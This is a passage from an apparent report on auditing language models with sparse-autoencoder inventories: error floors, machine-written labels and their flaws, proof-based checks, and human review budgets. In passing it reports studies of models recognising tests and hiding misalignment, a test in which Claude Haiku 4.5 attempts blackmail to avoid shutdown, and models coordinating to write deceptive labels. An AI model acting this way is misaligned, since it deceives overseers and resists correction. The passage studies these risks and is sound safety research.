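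Engels and colleagues studied published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The linear part was smaller in larger dictionaries, as expected if the additional latents were capturing missing features. But in the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a fixed number of active latents. If this trend continues, no increase in dictionary size will remove the nonlinear part, which would help explain the floor in the scaling laws.

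Large and small dictionaries did worst on the same tokens. If a dictionary does badly on a passage, an auditor should therefore expect a larger one to do badly there too.

Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part to test whether the two differ. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable by an automatic measure. These small differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but it could still contain many. The nonlinear part also affects the model's performance, since each part of the error increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

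The researchers had limited success in reducing the nonlinear part. A slower but more thorough search for the best latents on each token cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for the components that feed into the layer did somewhat better, predicting 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error.

Later dictionaries haven't got rid of the residual either. At the end of 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described it as "significant approximation error which shows no signs of going away", and Koriagin and colleagues also found an error floor in 2026. DeepMind's team notes that larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones leave over, so at least some of the residual has meaning. Auditors therefore can't ignore it as they could if it were only noise, which Gao and colleagues had suggested it might be.

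### Whether full coverage is attainable

Researchers disagree about whether these gaps are temporary. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote optimistically about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that researchers want something impossible, a description of a model with terabytes of weights that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, the model could probably be much smaller. A short description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the risky ones.

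This is a strong argument against short summaries, but an inventory doesn't have to be short. A billion entries with 50-character labels would take up 50 gigabytes, which is easy to store but far too much to read. The objection therefore applies to inventories mainly because people couldn't survey them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule.

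Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that looking inside models was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he gives up this view, partly because it is so hard to prove that something is absent. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model to rule out deception. An auditor who examined 99.99 percent of an inventory with 12 million entries would still leave 1,200 unexamined.

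In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could avoid this problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they covered. Nanda added that a reconstruction can carry information nobody understands, for example in the exact strengths of the latents. A model running on reconstructions might therefore keep its deceptive behaviour even if every latent had a plausible label.

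Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes the more modest hope as picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model is using 90 percent of the time. The protection this would give depends on which concepts are missing. If the gaps were random, monitoring would probably detect at least one concept in a plan that involved several suspicious ones. But if the missing tenth consists of the rarest concepts, monitoring the model for longer won't help. Nanda also allows that large numbers of capable AI researchers could change the outlook, perhaps by inspecting every latent in detail.

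DeepMind's team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and judges methods by whether they help with specific tasks. One of its examples is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method. The researchers detected a problem while understanding very little of the model, but the result gave them no basis for declaring the model safe.

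*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who take this approach may keep whatever improves a score and abandon work that leads to understanding. Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, makes a fuller case for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Gao argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from current ones. Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding with increasingly strict tests.

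One such test replaces the activations of latents with values predicted from their written explanations, then checks whether the model still works. It measures how much of the model people have explained, not just how much the dictionary has preserved. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using simple patterns of tokens as explanations. These explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring tokens alone would, but that is a low standard. In an essay, Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can devise. Gao's nearer-term goal is to understand a model like GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and Gao grants that full understanding might be impossible.

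The two camps therefore differ less about today's tools than about what further research could achieve. In a reply to Gao's essay, one reader argued that no one could ever keep every detail of a capable model in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to a question wouldn't solve the problem, because a complete answer would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

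## Naming the entries by machine and checking the names

Auditors can look up part of an inventory only if its entries have names. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live latents, and a person labelling one a minute would need more than a hundred working years. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels, and usually have language models check them too.

### How a language model writes a label

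Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked it what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The explanation was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, while the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

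Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the models under study and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description. One latent was active on "return", "retreat" and "regression", and its label described words for movement or change that often indicate a return.

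To score a label, Paulo and colleagues used a method they call detection, in which they gave a language model the label and a mixture of excerpts and asked which excerpts would activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, they marked some tokens in each excerpt and asked the model whether those were the ones that activate the latent. Both methods require far less computation than the method of Bills and colleagues, which predicted every activation. The table gives the costs that Paulo and colleagues estimated with Llama 3.1 70B at 2024 prices, and the cost of the same work for 12 million latents.

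| Step | Cost per 100,000 latents | Cost for 12 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $20 | $2,400 |
| Scoring by detection | $588 | $71,000 |
| Scoring by fuzzing | $676 | $81,000 |
| Predicting activations token by token | $18,700 | $2.2 million |

Checking a label by detection or fuzzing costs about 30 times as much as writing it, but the two checks together would still cost far less than training the dictionary. The scores agree fairly well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection on 81 labels.

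A label tends to be too narrow when it is based only on the texts that activate a latent most strongly, and it can be too vague when the excerpts come from the whole range of activations. In a dictionary with 131,000 latents, about 15 percent were never active in the 10 million tokens, so this method had no excerpts from which to label them. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 percent were inactive, but auditors looking for a rare danger may not know what text would activate the latent for it.

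People have contributed labels too. Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 neurons and experimented early on with collecting explanations from the public. In November 2026, it announced a total of 1.3 million community explanations, about a ninth of the number needed for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

### Why a wrong label can score well

Leo Gao, who worked with Bills on the GPT-2 study, found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". As Gao and colleagues later pointed out, an explanation that covers every instance of "stop" gets a high score for this neuron, although it is much too broad. Two measures show what is wrong with it:

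precision = (texts that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all texts that fit the label)

recall = (texts that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all texts that activate the unit)

Suppose a neuron activates only on excerpts that contain "don't stop" or "can't stop". If 1,000 excerpts contain "stop" and 50 of these activate the neuron, the label "stop" has a recall of 100 percent, because it fits all 50. Its precision is only 5 percent, because it also fits 950 excerpts that don't activate the neuron.

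A typical test would rarely detect this. If it uses 100 excerpts that activate the neuron and 100 random ones that don't, there is about a 9 percent chance that at least one of the random ones contains "stop". Otherwise, the label gets a perfect score.

A label that is right 95 percent of the time on a balanced test can still be almost useless for finding the contexts that activate a latent, because those contexts are rare. According to Paulo and colleagues, a latent is typically active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts, or fewer than 100 in a million. If it were active in 100 of a million contexts, someone using the label would correctly pick out 95 of them but also about 50,000 others. Fewer than one in 500 of the contexts picked out would activate the latent.

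A better test would include near misses, such as "stop" without "don't", but someone has to find them. Measuring precision on ordinary text takes a great many excerpts, and Gao and colleagues call this extremely expensive when GPT-4 makes the predictions. They add that the problem is worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are rarer and more specific.

Detection and fuzzing also ignore how strongly a latent responds. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct label and a false one that swapped strong and medium activation. Both labels predicted activity on the same texts, so yes-or-no scoring favoured the correct one for at most 22 latents. When they instead had a language model use the label to rank three texts by activation, the scoring favoured the correct label for all 80.

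They then used the ranking test on more than 28,000 latents from over 600 real autoencoders. The ranking was completely right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. It was slightly worse, at 61.8 percent, for the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation. These latents account for the largest share of what a dictionary reconstructs.

A label can also be accurate but fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 latents that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 101 of them were called "plural nouns". On average, a label narrowed the choice to about seven latents. Some repetition was to be expected, because many of the labels concern singular and plural forms and the latents came from several layers of two models. But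 an auditor who searched a long inventory for "deception" could also find many identical labels and have no way to tell which latent matters. McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish its latent from similar ones, which would take roughly 32 times as many queries as ordinary detection.

### How accurate current labels are

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, collected labels from three language models for all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers each examined a small selection of latents, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. By this estimate, the labels described 45 to 51 percent of the latents well. Most of the others responded to texts too varied for any label to summarize.

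The estimate is rough. On a reference set of 233 latents, the classifier's judgements scored between 0.23 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the researchers' own scored 0.60 to 0.65. One of the paper's authors settled the reference answers with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so those answers also involved some judgement.

Automatic scores did badly without people. When Kim and colleagues sorted the latents by fixed thresholds on the scores and similar measures, 58 percent of the latents with no coherent pattern were classed as well explained. An auditor who relied on the scores would have accepted the labels for these latents.

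Comparing entries also revealed faults that could not be seen in a single entry. One latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another on "state". Both labels seemed accurate, but the first latent apparently covered every "sta" word except "state". This looks like absorption, and a reviewer who read only the first label would miss the exception.

Wrong labels cause further errors when researchers use them as an answer key. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares new explanations of latents with the original machine-written labels. In a review of the apparent mistakes, 43.5 percent were traced to poor original labels and 27 percent to the new explanations. The rest came from the language model grader or from latents too rare to describe reliably.

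Some newer methods test a label and then revise it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to neurons in three models. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66, with little further gain after five rounds. The paper also reports an average of two to five meanings per neuron, far more than Cammarata's estimate suggests, though such counts depend on how finely one divides meanings.

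Sparse autoencoders reduce the mixing of concepts within single units but don't eliminate it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified the units most active on each of four parts of speech. Among the model's neurons, about 38 percent of these units appeared in all four groups, compared with 18 percent in a dictionary of 16,000 latents. One short label is unlikely to properly describe a latent shared by all four.

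For some purposes, researchers can discard latents with poor labels. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-written text from latents whose labels scored above 0.7. One version did as well on unfamiliar text with only these latents as with all of them, scoring 92.2 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Auditors who want to give an all-clear can't discard latents this way, because whatever those latents represent is still in the model.

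### Whether labels predict what a latent does

Most labels describe the text that activates a unit, but auditors also need to know how the unit affects the model's behaviour. In an example from OpenAI, a neuron that is active on full stops might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or might help it count sentences, and a label such as "full stops" doesn't distinguish between the two.

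*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons correctly described what activated the neurons, and whether the neurons played a causal role in representing the concepts named. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and "little to no causal efficacy" on the second.

Paulo and colleagues compared each latent's ordinary label, which describes the text that activates it, with a description of how changing the latent affects what the model writes. They found a slight negative correlation between the label's score and how well the second description matched the model's output. One latent made Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. An auditor who discarded latents with low-scoring labels might discard some whose effects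 are easy to describe. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore scores each description separately on the inputs that activate a latent and on the latent's effect on the output.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that similar labels can be misleading. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two of its active latents both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent was involved in writing colours as computer codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

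Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, with only one in each group that changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the right one. A score of 0 means it always put the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given the texts that most strongly activate each latent, which are the usual evidence for writing labels, it scored 0.457. When it was also given the tokens each latent promoted directly and the later latents it influenced, the score improved to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but with the usual evidence alone, Claude did barely better than guessing.

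Latents related to the same concept can affect a model's behavior differently, which can matter for safety. In a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, researchers tried strengthening several latents related to desperation. One led the model to attempt blackmail, while the others had no effect. Its links to later latents suggested acting on desperation, whereas the others were linked to latents for only discussing it. A reviewer who had only the label "desperation" could easily have picked the wrong latent.

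A latent's effect can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose label referred to the model's reminders that it is an AI. Adding a moderate amount of this latent replaced the reminders with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. They found a clearer switch in Gemma 2 2B. They also searched 50 latents in one of the models and found no other clear case, largely because strong changes degraded the text.

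### Errors across 12 million labels

If 1 percent of 12 million labels made a harmful entry look harmless, an auditor who used the labels to decide what to read would skip 120,000 harmful entries. That is 40 times the 3,000 entries a team might have time to read, and nothing would distinguish the skipped harmful entries from the harmless ones.

If dangerous entries are rare, most errors will be false alarms. Suppose 1,200 of the 12 million entries are dangerous, and the labels mislead reviewers about 1 percent of the dangerous entries and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The labels would hide 12 dangerous entries and make about 120,000 harmless ones look dangerous. Reviewers who read a random 3,000 of the entries that look dangerous would find about 30 of the 1,200 that are.

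Checking a random sample can't rule out errors in a list of 12 million labels. If reviewers check 3,000 labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent, which still allows for up to about 12,000 wrong labels.

Auditors could have a second language model check the first model's work. If it also missed 1 percent of errors, independently of the first, the number of misfiled entries would fall from 120,000 to 1,200. But two models that see the same excerpts are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If they shared half of their errors, about 60,000 entries would remain misfiled. Errors may also not be accidental, since Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

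### The comparison with computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians have long debated whether a machine's check can replace a person's reading. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and relied on a computer to check them.

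In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem brought a kind of experiment into mathematics. Mathematicians accept a traditional proof because they can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this with the computer's part of the new proof, so mathematicians had to rely on evidence that the computer was trustworthy.

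Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon so much that they start accepting "Simon says" as a proof. An appeal to a computer has the same form and is better only because we have good reasons to trust computers. An auditor who accepts a label because a language model gave it a high score makes the same kind of appeal, but with much weaker reasons for trust, given how many faulty labels pass.

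Computer proofs have become far more trustworthy since then. By 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner had produced a version of the four colour proof in which a program called Coq checked every logical step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that computer checks confirmed it too.

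At 1,000 lines a day, a person would need about 2.7 years to read a million lines of Lean proofs. Mathematicians can trust the proofs without reading them all, because the part of Lean that checks them is a small program that people can read and that others have rewritten independently. The standard is also exact, since each step either follows from the rules or doesn't. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend, but that statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof. The source of the proof, whether a person or a language model, doesn't have to be trustworthy.

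The checker for labels is usually a language model with billions of parameters, which is too large for anyone to survey. There is no exact rule for deciding whether "deception" is the right name for a latent that is active on lies, crime novels and some card games. Machine checking can make an inventory more accurate, but it can't yet replace a person's reading the way it can for a proof.

A proof rewritten to be 200 times shorter still proves the same theorem, but cutting an inventory of 12 million entries by the same factor would leave 60,000. Unless the removed entries were duplicates, the shorter list would support a weaker claim.

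Some labels allow an exact check, such as the token patterns that Gao and colleagues used for latents in GPT-2. A program can tell whether a text matches a pattern, so it can calculate precision and recall without using another language model. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its matches were rarely wrong but it missed almost half of the cases. But token patterns can't express an idea such as "plans to deceive", and a test on sample texts doesn't prove anything about texts outside the sample.

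### Compact proofs about a model

A few researchers have tried to prove statements about a model's behaviour on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny transformers to read a short list of numbers and output the largest. They proved that each model gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

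The simplest proof is to run the model on every list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, this takes about 16.8 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. This method is impossible for a large language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some understanding of how the model works. These transformers had a single layer, which attended most to the largest number and copied it to the output. If a proof can show that the largest number always outweighs the others by a wide enough margin, it doesn't have to check each list separately. But where the mechanism is unexplained, the proof has to assume the worst case, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

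Gross and colleagues tested 102 ways of constructing such proofs on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less, but a more faithful understanding of the mechanism led to tighter guarantees. In this setting, researchers can therefore measure how good an explanation is by how short a proof it allows and how much that proof guarantees.

The main obstacle was small errors that accumulated with no apparent pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained effects can each move the result by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to no more than about 1, and the model will almost always be right. In the worst case they add up to 10, so a proof that uses no further information about them can't guarantee the answer. Larger models have far more of these effects.

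Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later applied the idea to other small networks in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, also from 2024. These networks had one hidden layer and had learned to combine pairs of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to test. Their proof ran three times faster than testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies of such networks gave no useful guarantee, which suggests they were less complete than they had seemed.

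A proof like this would be much better for an auditor than millions of labels, because people could rely on its conclusion without reading every entry. But these networks are tiny compared with a current language model, and each did a task with a known right answer. Researchers would need a definition of deception as exact as "the largest number in the list" before they could prove that a model never deceives anyone.

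## Setting the budget for human review

Until someone can prove that a large model never deceives anyone, people will have to read at least part of its inventory of concepts. They face two separate limits. A person can reason about only so many concepts at once, which limits the size of a single explanation, and a team can read only so many entries before the audit has to end. A team might read every node of a 200-node circuit without grasping how the nodes work together, or understand every entry it reads but reach only a tiny share of the list.

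### How many concepts people can use at once

The most direct evidence on the size of an explanation comes from image recognition. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations of a model that sorts photographs by type of scene. Each explanation is a list of concepts with positive or negative weights. The explanation for "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including a bed, which adds 4.2 to the score, and a coffee table, which subtracts 1.5. Some existing methods used as many as 1,197 concepts. Isaac Lage and colleagues had earlier studied the complexity of explanations, but only for decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules.

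The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person ten photographs. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see in the photograph. The page calculated a score for each of four types of scene from their answers, and the type with the highest score counted as their prediction of the model's choice. A fourth group saw only example photographs for each type of scene. The times per concept are calculated from the medians.

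| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Time per concept | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | – | 60.0% |

People given a longer list spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, and they missed more of the concepts present. They took 2.7 times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions were no better. Their predictions were much more accurate than guessing (25 percent) but hardly more accurate than those of people who saw only examples.

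Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations to 32 concepts at most, partly because of participants' preferences. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and saw how much accuracy each length gave, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6 percent chose 64. The experiment gives better evidence that recognition declines as concepts are added than that the limit should be exactly 32. The biggest drop came between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody had to recognise more than 32, so people's understanding may not change sharply at that point.

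It is hard to know how much of this applies to auditors. The participants had little background in machine learning and spent less than a minute on each photograph, while auditors can take notes and come back the next day. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't expect expertise to matter much for spotting objects in pictures, but they think a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation than a member of the public would.

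However, an auditor's explanations are more complicated than those in the experiment. The experiment's 32 concepts add up, so a reader needs to know only 32 weights. The attribution graph with 55 nodes described earlier could have up to 1,485 links, and a reader has to follow the important ones to understand the result. Grouping nodes, as researchers already do, makes this easier. With 30 groups of 30 latents each, an auditor could look at 900 latents while seeing no more than 30 items at a time. The groups would have to be right, though, because the auditor would probably miss a latent in the wrong group.

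### How fast people review latents

Few studies that ask people to rate latents report how long the work takes, but Kim and colleagues do. Their three raters, all researchers, had a 30-minute tutorial and then worked for about two hours each. They compared pairs of similar latents to see whether one concept had been split arbitrarily between them, judged whether the labels of individual latents fitted, and worked out what had gone wrong when a label didn't fit.

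| Question | Judgements by all three | Average time, fastest to slowest researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Do these two latents split one concept arbitrarily? | 197 | 28 to 50 seconds |
| Does the label fit? | 129 | 45 to 56 seconds |
| What went wrong? | 147 | 50 to 65 seconds |

The researchers made 473 judgements in 371 minutes, or one every 47 seconds. They used software that laid out the examples for each latent and highlighted recurring words. They often disagreed. Pairs of researchers scored between 0.48 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about accepting a label when a latent's examples had no clear pattern. Preparing the reference answers for 233 latents took about eight hours, or two minutes per latent, so a more careful judgement takes more than twice as long.

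The order in which reviewers see the evidence can also affect their judgements. One researcher read a summary of the machine-written labels before reading the examples. For one latent, the summary was "missing", and the researcher rejected the label after finding few examples that matched. The researcher later saw that many of the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". This researcher reversed three judgements for this kind of reason, while the two who started with the examples didn't have the problem. Three people are too few to prove much, but hiding the label until a reviewer has looked at the examples takes no extra work.

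An auditor would probably be slower than these researchers, who only had to decide whether a label was accurate. To decide whether a latent is dangerous, an auditor also has to look at its effects and links. Even the third question, which the researchers found hardest, concerned only the label.

Other studies suggest how few latents people usually read. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compared two types of autoencoder in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Five raters judged 150 latents from one model and seven judged 192 from another, without knowing which type of autoencoder each latent came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters and sampled latents from 81 dictionaries. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at 30 latents per dictionary, with the 20 texts that activated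 each latent most strongly. The paper warns that raters may confidently explain a latent that really has several meanings, or miss a pattern too abstract to spot in the examples.

More recent studies use people mostly to check that a language model can do the rating. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether the interpretations of 40 latents were plausible. They agreed with each other on 92.5 percent (a kappa of 0.83), and one agreed with the automatic score on 38 of the 40, the other on 37. For *C²R* (2026), three people each made 450 predictions about when 30 latents would be active, and a language model's predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time. These results support using a model for the same narrow questions but not for much more, since a fault that affects one latent in a thousand would almost certainly not appear among 40.

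The kappa of 0.83 is also much higher than the scores in the study by Kim and colleagues, probably because people agree more easily on whether an interpretation is plausible than on which of five categories a latent belongs to. Reviewers who are asked "Is this dangerous?" without a definition of danger might agree even less. Before starting, a team could have every reviewer judge the same hundred entries and rewrite the instructions until their answers mostly match.

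Searching for a particular concept takes much less time than reading a list, though it works only for concepts that someone thinks to look for. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 participants up to 20 minutes to find the latent most relevant to "negative emotions", using search software and dictionaries with 16,384 latents per layer. If each search took the full 20 minutes, one person could look for a hundred concepts in about 33 hours.

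### The cost of reading everything

Reading the 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take 200,000 hours at one minute per entry. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need 111 years, and this dictionary covers only one layer. The next table shows how much the total depends on the time per entry. The first row uses the pace of the researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues, and the second uses the pace at which the reference answers were prepared. The third row is based on the assumption that two people each spend four minutes on an entry and that settling disagreements and recording the result takes two more minutes of work on average.

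| Time per entry | Entries read in 500 hours | Years for one person to read 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 47 seconds | 38,000 | 87 |
| 2 minutes | 15,000 | 222 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 1,111 |

Four people working full time would need a little over three weeks to complete 500 hours of review. The figure of a few thousand entries is roughly based on that amount of time. A team could read ten times as many, but only by looking at each one quickly.

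A large AI company could afford to have each entry in the inventory checked by one person for one minute. This would take 200,000 hours and cost $14 million at the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their researchers. A team of 111 people could finish in a year, but the company would first have to find and train that many people who can interpret latents, and by the time they finished it would probably have released newer models with different inventories. Separate dictionaries of the same size for 80 layers would raise the cost to about $1.1 billion.

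The budget also has to cover investigating the entries that reviewers flag. If they flagged 5 percent of 3,000 entries, they would have 150 to investigate. At three hours each, the time assumed earlier for one attribution graph, the investigations would take another 450 hours, nearly doubling the time the audit takes. A team that budgets only for reading will be tempted to flag fewer entries or to dismiss flags without checking them.

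Checking for faults such as absorption, which show up only when entries are compared, would take far longer. A list of N entries has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so even the 16,384 latents in the study by Kim and colleagues form 134 million pairs. They looked only at pairs of latents with fairly similar directions, and took an average of 36 seconds per pair. At that speed, one person would need 25 years to compare every pair in a list of 3,000 entries, and about 400 million years for a list of 12 million.

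Comparing each of the 12 million entries with only its ten nearest neighbours would still require at least 60 million comparisons and more than 300 years of work. It would also miss related latents that point in very different directions, as latents for the same curved concept can.

### Why reviewers miss rare entries

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a dangerous entry will recognise it, but people are bad at noticing things they rarely see. If 1,200 of the 12 million entries were dangerous, someone reading one entry a minute would come across a dangerous one about every 167 working hours, or roughly once a month.

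People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Research on it grew quickly after Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments on visual search in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people became four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

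The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all the cases the radiologists saw were positive. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, all six found the same seven, so those seven were visible to someone who expected to see them.

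The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. For example, the radiologists knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers in the second session. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, not more, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

People are much worse at finding extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game where players look for forbidden items in X-rayed bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those appearing less than 0.15 percent of the time. The 1,200 dangerous entries in the example would be rarer still, at 0.01 percent. However, people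 playing a phone game may take less care than auditors.

Some experiments haven't found the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarer lesions didn't lead to more misses, even among novices. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy. Many latents have vague labels and mixed examples, so auditors may not find dangerous entries as easy to recognise.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They distinguished between sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from anything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion substantially. Professionals were not reliably less affected than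 novices. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which makes people more reluctant to report anything. Auditors seldom get this feedback because nobody knows which entries are dangerous, so the shift may be smaller for them.

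Reviewers could also drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it they would earlier have left out. Judging entries is arguably more like sorting than like searching an image, so reviewers who go for days without seeing anything alarming might start flagging harmless entries. In either case, reviewers could judge the same entry differently on the first day and the tenth. A team can check for this by giving reviewers some entries twice, early and late in the audit.

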